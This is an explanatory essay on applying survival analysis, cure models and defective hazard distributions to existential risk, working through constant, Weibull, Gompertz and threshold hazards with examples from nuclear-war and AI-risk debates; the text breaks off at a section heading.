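# Mixture cure models and defective survival distributions as models of existential security

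## Survival curves, hazard rates and the argument that catastrophe is certain

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to fail, such as a machine breaking, a patient relapsing or a person dying. Most of its models assume that every subject eventually fails, but cure models allow for some that never do. After treatment for some cancers, a share of the patients never relapse, so the curve of patients still free of disease falls for some years and then levels off above zero. A mixture cure model describes such a curve by splitting the patients into those who will never relapse and those who would if they lived long enough. A defective distribution describes it without splitting the patients, using a distribution of failure times whose total probability is below 1. The remaining probability is the chance of never failing.

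The same mathematics can describe a civilization. A *world*, meaning one possible course of civilization, replaces the patient, and an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, replaces the relapse. If a world's survival curve levels off above zero, there is some chance that the catastrophe never happens. Writers in peace research, economics, philosophy and internet forums have developed parts of this application, using the same mathematics under other names.

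### The inevitability argument

According to one old argument, the survival curve cannot level off above zero. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same every year, p. A world survives one year with probability 1 − p and n years with probability (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, for any p above zero. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after one century, under 1 per cent after five, and about 1 in 23,000 after ten. At one in a million a year, the decline takes millions of years, but the chance of survival still approaches zero.

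People have mostly made this argument about nuclear war. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) recalled that the British novelist C. P. Snow had said on the front page of the New York Times in 1960 that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. They made no such cuts in that decade, and no nuclear war followed. Assuming a constant yearly risk supports a much weaker claim than Snow's. For war to be 99 per cent likely within ten years, the yearly risk must be about 37 per cent, and at that rate the chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1960 to Schelling's lecture would have been one in a billion.

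The phrase came back in the 1980s. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (Nye, 2023) quotes the anti-nuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, who said in 1984 that the build-up of weapons would make nuclear war "a mathematical certainty". Nye also reports the arithmetic that advocates of abolition use. One coin flip has a 50 per cent chance of heads, but ten flips have a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one, and in the same way a 1 per cent chance of war in forty years "becomes 99 percent after eight thousand years". The last figure is too high, because eight thousand years contain 200 periods of forty years, and 1 − 0.99^200 is about 87 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take some 18,300 years. The error doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the probability eventually approaching 100 per cent.

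Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, defends a more careful version. He thinks the yearly risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, and he denies that human control over the risk changes the statistics. Murder is also under human control, he points out, yet in a city with ten murders a year one can be confident that somebody will be killed in the next decade. Deterrence has worked partly through skill and partly through luck, and "good luck eventually runs out". But Rendall concludes only that nuclear war is on its way barring major change, and he allows that if the risk is low enough, people may solve the problem first.

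Nye objects that coin flips are independent and human decisions are not. War was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962: the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened the leaders and they learned from it. He is surely right about the history. As a reply to the inevitability argument, though, the point about independence is incomplete. Suppose that in every year, whatever has happened before, the chance of war given peace so far is at least one in ten thousand. Then the chance of peace through n years is at most 0.9999^n, and it goes to zero however strongly one year depends on another. What could save the peace is a risk that keeps falling, and for that the years may be independent or not. Nye reports the abolitionists' remark that a risk which people halve every year never reaches zero. That is true of each year's risk, but the total can still stay small, as in the physicist Richard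 Garwin's calculation, which The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes, that a 1 per cent risk falling by a fifth each year adds up to 5 per cent for all time. So Nye and Rendall differ less about probability theory than about whether states will in fact drive the risk down and keep driving it down. (Nuclear war is also a different event from existential catastrophe. An accidental war, as Nye says, might stay limited.)

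The philosopher Dupuy reaches a similar-sounding conclusion in *The War That Must Not Occur*. He holds that people may legitimately regard a monumental catastrophe as bound to occur once it is possible, because otherwise they would lack sufficient motive to delay it. He adds that people may be able to postpone it forever. He is giving advice about how to picture the future and doesn't estimate the probability of survival.

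Writers on artificial intelligence apply the same reasoning to misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with those of people. The forum post *Unaligned AI is coming regardless* argues that on a long enough timeline somebody, perhaps an unmonitored lone developer, will build such a system, even if earlier systems were successfully aligned. Each new system that someone releases is another trial. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, give a more guarded argument over a span of a few thousand years. In their view, AI development is a race that no one player can stop, and overseeing arbitrarily powerful systems would require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, but people can make them only so reliable. They estimate the probability of disaster rather than concluding that it is certain. A critic objected that nation-states also have conflicting goals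 but do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that over thousands of years nation-states also run a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe.

### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

To see when the inevitability argument works and when it fails, one needs three functions of time, with t = 0 as the present.

The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The *hazard rate* h(t) is the rate of catastrophe at time t, given survival until then. If the world is still intact at t, the probability of catastrophe over the next short interval of length Δ is about h(t)Δ. The *cumulative hazard* H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from now to time t. It is not a probability and can be larger than 1.

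A short derivation connects them. Cut the time from now to t into many steps of length Δ. A world that is intact at t has come through every step, so

S(t) ≈ (1 − h(t₁)Δ) × (1 − h(t₂)Δ) × (1 − h(t₃)Δ) × …

Take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For small x, log(1 − x) is close to −x, so log S(t) is close to −(h(t₁)Δ + h(t₂)Δ + h(t₃)Δ + …). As the steps shrink, the sum in brackets becomes H(t), and therefore

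S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Each factor in the product is already conditional on survival up to that step, so the steps do not have to be independent. If a narrow escape makes leaders more careful, the lower risk afterwards is part of h(t). The same mathematics therefore covers Nye's loaded dice.

As t grows, H(t) never decreases, so it either approaches a finite limit H(∞) or increases without bound. If the limit is finite, S(t) levels off at S∞ = exp(−H(∞)), which is positive even when H(∞) is large. For example, a total cumulative hazard of 2 leaves about a 14 per cent chance of never failing. If H(t) increases without bound, S(t) goes to zero. The chance of never failing is therefore positive exactly when the total cumulative hazard is finite. The limit S∞ is the *surviving fraction*, which statisticians call the cure fraction.

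The inevitability argument is a special case. Under a constant hazard λ, the cumulative hazard λt grows without limit, so the surviving fraction tends to zero. The same happens under any hazard that stays above some fixed positive number. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), who set out these standard definitions in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, find that the human death rate stops rising at around age 109 and is roughly constant from there. They find no maximum possible age in their data, yet under a constant death rate everybody eventually dies. Catastrophe can likewise be certain without there being a latest date by which it must happen.

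In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the same equations to civilization as a whole. They call the area under the hazard curve "cumulative risk" and conclude that survival is possible if and only if this area is finite, which roughly means that the world must keep getting safer. They include only man-made catastrophes in the hazard, citing an estimate that the natural hazard is below one in 870,000 per year. A natural hazard at that upper bound would add only about 0.01 to H over ten thousand years, but if it never declined, it would eventually bring the surviving fraction to zero by itself. "Surviving" in their model therefore means never suffering a man-made catastrophe, and a natural one may still come much later.

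### Existential security

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord named the hoped-for outcome *existential security*, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects what Ord wrote about it. He wants people to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, so that all future risk together fits within a strict "risk budget". He thinks zero risk is an impossible target, but also that a low, constant risk is not enough, because at a steady 1 per cent per century humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has existed so far.

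In the notation above, the budget is a cap on H(∞). A total risk of 10 per cent over all time allows a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, shared across all generations. The formula also relates the surviving fraction to existential security. For a world that has lasted until t, the chance of never failing afterwards is S∞/S(t), or exp(−(H(∞) − H(t))). If H(∞) is finite, the hazard still to come, H(∞) − H(t), shrinks towards zero as time passes, and this chance rises towards 1. A world with a positive surviving fraction may therefore be in great danger at first, but if it lasts, its total remaining risk eventually falls below any given level.

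All of this assumes that time is unlimited, which may be false. *What is existential security* points out that if the last stars die in a trillion years and the risk stays at 1 in 100 trillion per year until then, the total risk is only about 1 per cent. Such a world is secure for practical purposes, even though its annual risk never falls. The distinction between finite and infinite cumulative hazard matters most when the hazard is large compared with the time available.

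*State risk* adds to H(t) every year that a condition lasts, so the time spent in the condition matters. The risk of an asteroid strike is a state risk for as long as nobody can deflect asteroids. *Transition risk* arises once, in passing from one condition to another, for example when a civilization first builds some powerful technology. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, an internal paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, treats transition risk as a single impulse of hazard that multiplies S(t) by the same factor no matter when the transition happens.

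### One world instead of many patients

In a medical study, doctors can estimate S(t) by counting survivors. If five-year survival is 80 per cent, about 80 of every 100 such patients are alive after five years. A civilization's history happens only once, so its S(t) cannot be estimated this way. It instead describes an imaginary population of possible worlds, and the probabilities express uncertainty about which of those worlds is the actual one.

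Estimates of existential risk from AI have this character. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes P(doom), the usual name for such an estimate, as a subjective probability based on theoretical argument and expert judgment, with no standard method for calculating it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that there are no historical precedents or even close analogies to infer it from. Rendall likewise rejects historical frequencies as a guide to the risk of nuclear war, but thinks that theory and history together permit ballpark figures. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, which grew out of a suggestion to draw up a mortality table for the human species, concludes that not enough is known to make a sensible one. The equations hold for a single world as well as for a thousand patients, but a single world doesn't provide the data a statistician would normally use to choose a hazard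 curve.

### A world with a 5 in 6 chance of surviving its first century

Hazard curves are easier to compare when they share a starting figure. In 2020 Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at 1 in 6, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. *The Economics of p(doom)* restates this as a chance of extinction by 2100, which is narrower than what Ord meant, because people can survive an existential catastrophe. The running example uses his figure only as an illustration, giving the world a 5 in 6 chance of getting through its first century without such a catastrophe.

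The cumulative hazard over that century is log(6/5), or about 0.18, which spread evenly makes roughly 0.18 per cent a year. If the hazard stays constant, survival over n centuries is (5/6)^n. (Ord did not extend his estimate this way; he hopes that people will bring the risk down.)

| Centuries | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 83% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 69% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 16% |
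| 50 | 9.12 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 100 | 18.23 | about 1.2 in 100 million |

The chance drops below one half before the end of the fourth century.

The probability of surviving the first century fixes only one point on the survival curve. One person may think that every possible world faces the same constant hazard. Another may think that one possible world in six carries a danger that will destroy it within the first century, and that the other five are in no danger. Both put survival through the first century at 5 in 6, and observations made before the century ends need not make them disagree about that number. But the first person puts survival through two centuries at 69 per cent, while the second still puts it at 83 per cent. Their estimates for a hundred centuries differ by a factor of almost 70 million.

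## Falling hazards that end in certain catastrophe and falling hazards that do not

Nye's objection that leaders learn from narrow escapes describes a hazard rate that falls over time. A constant risk is then the wrong model, but a falling hazard doesn't guarantee that a world has any chance of lasting for ever. The hazard can keep falling towards zero and still add up to an infinite total, in which case every world eventually fails. If it falls somewhat faster, so that the total is finite, a share of worlds never fails.

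### Weibull hazards

Statisticians often describe a changing risk with the Weibull distribution, whose cumulative hazard is

H(t) = (t/λ)^k.

The constant λ sets the time scale. At t = λ, the cumulative hazard is 1 and 37 per cent of worlds are still intact. The constant k sets the shape. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is above 1, it rises, as it does for machines that wear out, and if k is below 1, it falls for ever. But for any positive k, the cumulative hazard (t/λ)^k grows without bound, so S(t) goes to zero.

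If k = 0.5 in the running example and t is in centuries, H(t) is 0.18 × √t. The hazard is about 9 per cent per century at the end of the first century, 0.9 per cent after 100 centuries and 0.09 per cent after 10,000. The chance of survival falls to 16 per cent at 100 centuries and to about 1.2 in 100 million at 10,000. A constant hazard of 0.18 per century gives the same two chances after 10 and 100 centuries, because √100 is 10 and √10,000 is 100, so the decline in the hazard only delays catastrophe.

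After a million years, people in such a world would face a risk below one in a thousand per century, and falling. Their chance of never failing would still be zero, as it was at the start, even though they might well say that their risk was low and would stay low. Ord's budget for existential security excludes this case because it caps the total of all future risk, whereas a cap on the risk per century, however strict, would allow it.

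A Weibull model makes eventual catastrophe certain for every allowed choice of λ and k. The hazard is the slope of H, which is h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1), and multiplying it by t gives kH(t). Since H(t) grows without bound, the hazard eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/t. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as 1/t^(1−k), which is slower than 1/t because k must be positive. If k were zero or negative, (t/λ)^k would not start at zero and grow, as a cumulative hazard must. Fitting a Weibull curve to data therefore assumes that every world eventually fails.

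Human childhood is a real example of such a hazard. According to *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2* (2015), US death rates fell through childhood roughly as 1/t^0.88 in 1923 and 1/t^0.65 in 1910, where t is age. These exponents match Weibull curves with k of about 0.12 and 0.35. In adulthood the death rate doubles about every ten years. If the childhood decline had continued forever, people would have lived enormously long lives, but all of them would still have died. This eventual certainty can matter very little in practice, since with k = 0.12 the chance of survival in the running example takes about 6.8 million years to fall to 50%.

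### The boundary near 1/t

The dividing line lies close to a hazard that falls as 1/t. If the hazard is c/t, each doubling of a world's age, from 1 century to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on, adds the same amount to H, c × log 2, because the hazard halves while the time spent doubles. The doublings never end, so H grows without bound. If the hazard falls more slowly, each doubling adds more than the one before. If it falls as 1/t^p with p above 1, each doubling adds only 2^(1−p) times as much as the one before, so the amounts form a geometric series with a finite sum.

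A hazard of exactly c/t is infinite at t = 0, so it is easier to work with c/(1 + t). The cumulative hazard is then c log(1 + t), and

S(t) = (1 + t)^(−c).

In the running example c is about 0.26. The chance of survival falls to one half at 13 centuries, 30 per cent at 100 centuries and 9 per cent at 10,000. It tends to zero, so every world eventually fails. But the expected lifetime of a world is the area under its survival curve, and for this curve the area is infinite whenever c is 1 or less. The chance of survival falls so slowly that a few very long-lived worlds make the average infinite. An infinite life expectancy is therefore no evidence that a world might last for ever.

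The same is true of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it will continue to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) assumes that expected remaining life is a fixed multiple a of present age, and derives from this a power law for lifetimes. The hazard at age L is then (1 + 1/a)/L, or 2/L if expected remaining life equals present age. The hazard falls with every year of survival, but eventual failure is still certain.

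Even this much improvement is hard to find among natural species. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) contrasts a power-law curve, on which a species' chances improve with age, with memoryless extinction, in which age makes no difference. It concludes that extinction is memoryless among the even-toed hoofed mammals. Anders Sandberg, whose *Survivorship curves and existential risk* applied these curves to humanity in February 2017, collected similar findings. Among the shelled plankton called foraminifera, the risk of extinction seems to rise slightly with the age of a species, from 8 per cent per million years at age one million to 17 per cent at age 40 million. In other data on marine plankton, the risk may fall slightly. Sandberg concluded that the extinction of natural species is roughly exponential, which means that the hazard is roughly constant. No other species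 tries to reduce its own risk of extinction, so we can infer little from these records about a civilization that does.

Beyond the boundary, where p is above 1, a hazard of c/(1 + t)^p has a total of c/(p − 1), so the surviving fraction is exp(−c/(p − 1)). In the running example, 69 per cent of worlds never fail when p = 2, about 7 per cent when p = 1.1, and about 3 in a trillion when p = 1.01. A hazard that falls only just fast enough to leave survivors therefore leaves so few that, for most purposes, it is equivalent to one that leaves none.

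*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) examines how anything, from computer files to a civilization, might last forever. It measures total risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's risk that would give the same chance of survival as the whole infinite future. If the chance of surviving year n is exp(−c/n^(1+ε)), there are at least 1/ε years at risk, and more than a hundred when ε = 0.01.

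A hazard that never rises must fall faster than 1/t to leave survivors. The stretch from t/2 to t adds at least t × h(t)/2 to the total hazard, and if the total is finite, this amount must tend to zero as t grows. But falling faster than 1/t is not always enough, so 1/t is not the exact boundary. For example, a hazard of 1/(t log t) falls faster than 1/t, but its total grows as log(log t), which has no limit. This growth is very slow. Counting from t = e, or 2.7 centuries, the total takes about 500 million centuries to reach 3.

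### Yearly cuts in the risk of nuclear war

Policy discussions tend to describe a falling risk by the proportion cut each year. For a hazard that falls as 1/t^p, that proportion is about p/t. Catastrophe is certain if p is 1 or less. To avoid that certainty, people must still be cutting the risk by more than about 1 per cent a year after a hundred years, and by more than about 0.1 per cent a year after a thousand.

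In Garwin's calculation, a yearly risk that starts at 1 per cent falls by the same proportion, a fifth, every year. Nye records that Garwin presented it at a discussion of nuclear strategy at Columbia University's law school, which Harper's Magazine printed in June 1985. The yearly risks add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.8), or 5 per cent. The exact probability of catastrophe is 4.9 per cent, because adding the risks counts some worlds more than once. Nearly nine tenths of the risk comes in the first ten years.

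The result depends on both how fast the risk falls and whether it keeps falling. If people cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the probability that war eventually comes is 63 per cent instead of 5 per cent. If they manage Garwin's cuts for twenty years and then stop, the yearly risk stays at about 0.012 per cent. Even this small hazard floor brings the chance of having avoided war below one half after about 6,000 years.

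*The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) works out the general case, assuming a starting probability of war and an annual reduction factor. If the reduction factor is constant, the probability of eventual war stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. It goes to 1 if the risk is never reduced, or if the proportion by which people reduce it itself "decreases at a constant rate". The paper's numerical trade-offs between the starting risk and the reduction factor show that the reduction factor is especially important.

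Shrinking cuts are the surprising case, because eventual catastrophe can be certain even though the risk falls every year. Suppose that the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent, that the first cut is 20 per cent, and that each later cut is a tenth smaller than the one before (18 per cent, then 16.2, then 14.6). The risk levels off at 0.12 per cent a year, about an eighth of where it began, and the chance of continued peace drops below one half in a little over five centuries. So an arms control programme that runs out of easy measures can leave eventual catastrophe certain even if no one abandons it.

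Some shrinking cuts, however, leave survivors. Cuts of roughly 2/n in year n shrink forever, but they make the risk fall as 1/n², which is fast enough to leave survivors. Cuts that shrink by a constant proportion end in war because they eventually drop below 1/n.

### The defective Gompertz distribution

If people cut the risk continuously instead of once a year, and always at the same proportional rate β, the hazard is μ·exp(−βt), where μ is its starting value. Adding it up gives

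H(t) = (μ/β)(1 − exp(−βt)).

As t grows, the exponential term vanishes, H levels off at μ/β, and the surviving fraction approaches exp(−μ/β). This limit depends only on the ratio of the initial hazard μ to the rate of decline β, so halving μ raises it as much as doubling β.

Survival models usually require the cumulative hazard to grow without bound. *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) bases this requirement on the assumption that whatever stimulus causes the event is inexhaustible. Defective distributions drop the requirement. The standard example is the Gompertz distribution, whose hazard usually rises exponentially, as adult death rates do. It becomes defective when the parameter for the hazard's growth is negative, as Silva Neto, Louzada Neto and Tomazella (2025) explain in *Regression Modeling for Cure Factors on Uterine Cancer Data*. The share of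 patients who never relapse then follows from the two existing parameters, whereas a mixture cure model needs a separate parameter for it. *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (Peres, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Cantor and Shuster.

Medical statisticians like the Gompertz distribution partly because they need not decide beforehand whether anybody is cured. *A New Approach for Bayesian Joint Modeling of Longitudinal and Cure-Survival Outcomes* (Silva Neto, Rue and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to a trial of epilepsy drugs and found a negative parameter estimate, which suggested that some patients would never have another treatment failure. Under this model, everyone eventually fails if the fitted hazard rises or stays constant, and some never do if it falls at all. A Gompertz hazard cannot fall slowly enough for everyone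 to fail eventually, as a Weibull hazard can.

Suppose the hazard in the running example halves every century. The second century adds half as much to H as the first, the third adds a quarter as much, and the total is twice the first century's amount. The surviving fraction is therefore (5/6)², or 25/36, about 69 per cent. In Eubanks's version of this formula, if the first period's chance of survival is p and each later period has b times the hazard of the one before, the chance of surviving for ever is p^(1/(1−b)), where 1/(1−b) is his number of periods at risk. With halving, there are two centuries at risk. If the hazard falls by a tenth each century, there are ten, and the surviving fraction is 16 per cent. If it falls by a hundredth, there are a hundred, and the fraction is about 1.2 in 100 million.

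Peres and colleagues consider it an important limitation that this hazard can only fall. The limitation is serious for existential risk because the hazard may well be rising now, and Sandberg expects new dangerous technologies to have added to it. But a temporary rise adds only a finite amount to H, so it lowers the surviving fraction without bringing it to zero, provided the hazard later falls fast enough.

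### Growing populations and independent copies

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg also describes a situation that produces this hazard. He supposes that the chance of a disaster killing more than N people falls as 1/N^α and that the population grows exponentially at a rate G. A disaster has to be large enough to kill everybody, so the hazard falls as exp(−αGt), which is the Gompertz hazard with β = αG. Some populations die out early, but many grow too large for almost any disaster to wipe out. With slower growth the boundary matters again. If the population grew in proportion to t, the hazard would fall as 1/t^α, and long-run survival would require α to be above 1.

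Eubanks makes a related calculation about copies. Suppose someone stores data on one hard drive in the first year, adds another every year, keeps each in a separate place and replaces any that fail. The data are lost only if all the drives fail in the same year. If each drive has a chance q of failing in a given year, the probability of losing the data in year n is q^n, so the hazard falls exponentially even though the number of copies grows by only one a year. With q = 0.5, the data have a 29 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the number of copies grew only as log n, the chance of losing them all would fall as a power of 1/n, and the data could still last for ever if q was below about 37 per cent.

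Both results depend on the copies failing independently. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet that destroys every copy at once. Any constant yearly chance of such an event makes eventual loss certain, however many copies there are. Sandberg has the same worry about disasters that grow with the population or strike many places together. I think shared dangers matter more for a civilization than independent ones, because redundancy reduces the independent ones so quickly that they soon add almost nothing to H.

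Eubanks adds a difficulty for a civilization that has no copies and must rely on its intelligence to survive. Such a civilization can change its own rules, and Turing's halting problem implies that no general procedure can determine whether a self-modifying system will eventually destroy itself. He proposes multiplying the civilization's chance of survival by 1 − Ω, where Ω is the uncomputable probability that a randomly chosen program halts. This argument is weaker than it looks because a civilization is not a random program. Even if the factor applied, it would lower the surviving fraction only once and leave it above zero.

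### A safety margin that drifts away from failure

The hazard can also follow from an underlying quantity that fluctuates. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models in which failure happens when such a quantity first reaches a threshold. The quantity may be a patient's health. In a 1972 model of industrial strikes, it is the distance between the positions of management and labour, and the strike ends when that distance reaches zero. In a model of existential catastrophe, it would be a world's safety margin.

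Suppose the margin starts at x and catastrophe happens if it ever reaches zero. Over a short time Δ, the margin changes by a normally distributed amount with mean vΔ and variance σ²Δ, where v is the drift and σ measures the size of the random swings. Let q(x) be the probability that a world with margin x ever fails. To lose a margin of x + y, a world must first lose y and then lose x. The chance of the second loss doesn't depend on how the first happened, so q(x + y) = q(x)q(y), and q must have the form exp(−θx).

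To find θ, let the short time Δ pass. The chance of eventual failure now must equal the average of what it will be a moment later, so exp(−θ × change in margin) must average 1. For a normal change with this mean and variance, the average is exp(−θvΔ + θ²σ²Δ/2), which equals 1 only if θ = 0 or θ = 2v/σ². When v is positive, a large enough margin makes failure unlikely, so θ cannot be zero, and the surviving fraction is

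S∞ = 1 − exp(−2vx/σ²).

When v is zero or negative, only θ = 0 gives a valid probability, so failure is certain. When v is positive, doubling the size of the random swings raises the probability of failure as much as dividing the starting margin by four.

The failure times in this model follow the inverse Gaussian distribution, which becomes defective when the drift leads away from the threshold. In that case, the hazard starts near zero, rises to a peak and then falls, roughly exponentially in the long run. If there is no drift, the hazard eventually falls as 1/(2t), which is too slow to prevent certain failure. If the drift leads towards the threshold, the hazard settles at a positive constant. Holding the safety margin steady on average is therefore not enough, because a run of bad luck will eventually use it up.

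In the running example, the margin is measured in units of its typical random swing over a century, so σ = 1. For each drift, the starting margin is set so that the chance of surviving the first century is 5 in 6. The surviving fraction is zero without drift, 23 per cent with a drift of 0.1 per century, 65 per cent with 0.5, and 78 per cent with 1.

Ecologists use this model to forecast the extinction of species. In *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk*, Hakoyama (2025) takes the logarithm of population size as the fluctuating quantity and one remaining individual as the threshold. In one example, a population of 100 with a drift of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 per year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever dying out, and about two thirds of that chance falls within the first fifty years. The drift equals the growth rate of the expected population size minus half the variance. A population whose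 expected size grows by 4 per cent a year, with a variance of 0.1, therefore has a drift of −0.01 and is certain to die out. The expected size still grows because a few lucky populations become huge.

Researchers disagree about how far ahead such forecasts can reach. Hakoyama reports that Fieberg and Ellner found in 2000 that reliable estimates were possible only for periods 10 to 20 per cent as long as ecologists had monitored a species. On that rule, a forecast for the next century would need 500 to 1,000 years of records. Hakoyama replies that precision also depends on the risk itself, and that even limited data can be enough to establish that the probability of extinction is very low or very high. Using two 64-year records of Japanese eel harvests, he finds extinction probabilities far below the thresholds for classifying a species as threatened.

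His reply is less reassuring for a civilization, because nobody has a yearly count of its safety margin. Even with a perfect record, a small drift would be hard to distinguish from zero. In this model, the standard error of the estimated drift after T centuries is σ/√T. In the running example, it would take 400 centuries to distinguish a drift of 0.1 from zero by two standard errors, although the surviving fraction is 23 per cent with a drift of 0.1 and zero with no drift.

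### Every danger has to decline

Lee and Whitmore write that if a model takes account of all the competing causes of failure, eventual failure from some cause is generally assured. A chance of never failing appears when the model covers only some of the causes. For example, a patient cured of cancer still dies of something else. Existential catastrophe covers every cause by definition, so the cured patients in medical cure models are no precedent for a world that never fails.

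Their remark is a generalization about patients and machines, though, not a theorem. Hazards from separate causes add, so with a finite number of causes, the cumulative hazard over all time is finite exactly when it is finite for each cause. *Regression Analysis of Cure Rate Models with Competing Risks* (2024) imposes this condition in a model with several independent causes, each with its own inverse Gaussian distribution. In that model, patients can be cured only if every distribution is defective. Great success against engineered pandemics would therefore not secure a world whose risk of nuclear extinction stayed constant or fell only as 1/t.

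### Curves that look alike at first

The table shows the chance of survival in the running example under six hazards. All of them agree on the first century.

| Hazard | 1 century | 2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 83% | 69% | 16% | 1.2 in 100 million | practically 0 | 0 |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 83% | 77% | 56% | 16% | 1.2 in 100 million | 0 |
| c/(1 + t) | 83% | 75% | 53% | 30% | 9% | 0 |
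| c/(1 + t)^1.1 | 83% | 75% | 56% | 37% | 19% | 7% |
| Safety margin, drift 0.5 | 83% | 75% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Gompertz, halving each century | 83% | 76% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Three of the hazards give a 75 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, but their surviving fractions are 0, 7 and 65 per cent. Two of them, the Weibull hazard and c/(1 + t)^1.1, also give the same 56 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, even though the surviving fraction is 0 for the Weibull hazard and 7 per cent for c/(1 + t)^1.1.

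The two hazards that match most closely in the early years are c/(1 + t), under which every world eventually fails, and the halving Gompertz hazard, under which 69 per cent of worlds never fail. Their survival curves stay within a tenth of a percentage point of each other throughout the first century. A statistician who could observe many worlds would need to follow more than 100,000 of them for that century before expecting the data to favour the correct curve by 20 to 1.

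Medical statisticians face a milder form of the same problem. Sanyal (2026), in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, warns that a plateau in an observed survival curve is not enough to establish a cure, which also requires a statistical model, assumptions about the tail of the curve and sufficiently long follow-up. For a civilization, whether catastrophe is certain depends almost entirely on the assumptions about the tail, since it is certain under a falling Weibull hazard but not under a falling Gompertz hazard.

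## Mixture cure models: a share of worlds that never fail

In the models so far, every world starts with the same prospects, and the survival curve levels off above zero only if the hazard falls fast enough. It can also do so when no world's hazard changes. Suppose some worlds are never in danger and the rest face a constant hazard. The endangered worlds gradually fail while the safe ones remain, so the average hazard among the surviving worlds falls towards zero.

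### Boag's breast cancer patients

Medical statisticians developed this model for cancer patients. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1949 paper by J. W. Boag. Boag had collected records from several centres in England and noticed that the survival times of patients who died of their cancer followed a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of late deaths. If a group also contained many people alive and free of symptoms ten years after treatment, he wrote, "we should conclude that a proportion of the patients was permanently cured".

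He fitted a model with a cured share to follow-up data on 121 women with breast cancer. Beyond about 90 months after diagnosis, their survival curve is flat except for one death at 120.6 months. Maller and colleagues estimate the cured share in his data at 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 to 48 per cent. *Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017) gives a clearer example, from 286 patients whose breast cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. The share whose cancer has not spread to distant organs falls to around 60 per cent and then stays level for about 2,770 days, or more than seven years.

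Later statisticians made the model more flexible. In 1952 Berkson and Gage gave the uncured patients a constant hazard. In 1977 Farewell let the probability of cure depend on a patient's characteristics, and in 1982 he let the timing of failure among the uncured depend on them too. Economists call the same models "split population models" and use them to study, for example, unemployed people, some of whom never find another job. Engineers use them for devices, some of which never break.

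### Who fails, and when

The mixture cure model is

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S_u(t).

A share π of worlds is secure and never fails. The other worlds are susceptible, and S_u(t) is the share of them still intact at time t. S_u(t) starts at 1 and tends to zero, because every susceptible world eventually fails. S(t) therefore tends to π, which is the surviving fraction.

The number π determines what share of worlds is susceptible, the function S_u determines when those worlds fail, and different factors can influence each. When Amico and Van Keilegom fitted the model to the 286 patients, age and menopausal status affected whether the cancer would ever spread, while tumour size and oestrogen-receptor status affected how soon it spread in the patients who were not cured.

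In the running example, let the share of secure worlds, π, be 1/2, and let a susceptible world have a 2 in 3 chance of surviving a century. The chance of surviving the first century is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 5/6, as required. Any π from 0 to 5/6 can give the same result, provided that the susceptible worlds fail at a matching rate. At π = 0, every world is susceptible and eventually fails, as in an ordinary survival model. At π = 5/6, every susceptible world must fail within the century.

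Felizzi, Paracha and colleagues (2021) explain, in *Mixture Cure Models in Oncology*, a version of the model in which cured patients still die at the same rate as other people of their age, sex and country, so the constant π is multiplied by a survival curve for the general population. One can treat natural catastrophes the same way. Suppose that half of all worlds are safe from man-made catastrophe, and that every world also faces a natural hazard of one in 870,000 per year, the upper bound that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. The chance of surviving a million years is then 16 per cent instead of 50.

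Medical papers vary in how broadly they define "cured". Of the 26 methods Sanyal reviews, 18 define a cured person as immune to every event in the model, and eight as immune to one event but still at risk of others. Existential security requires the broader definition, so here a secure world is one that no catastrophe of any kind will ever end.

### A falling hazard without any improvement

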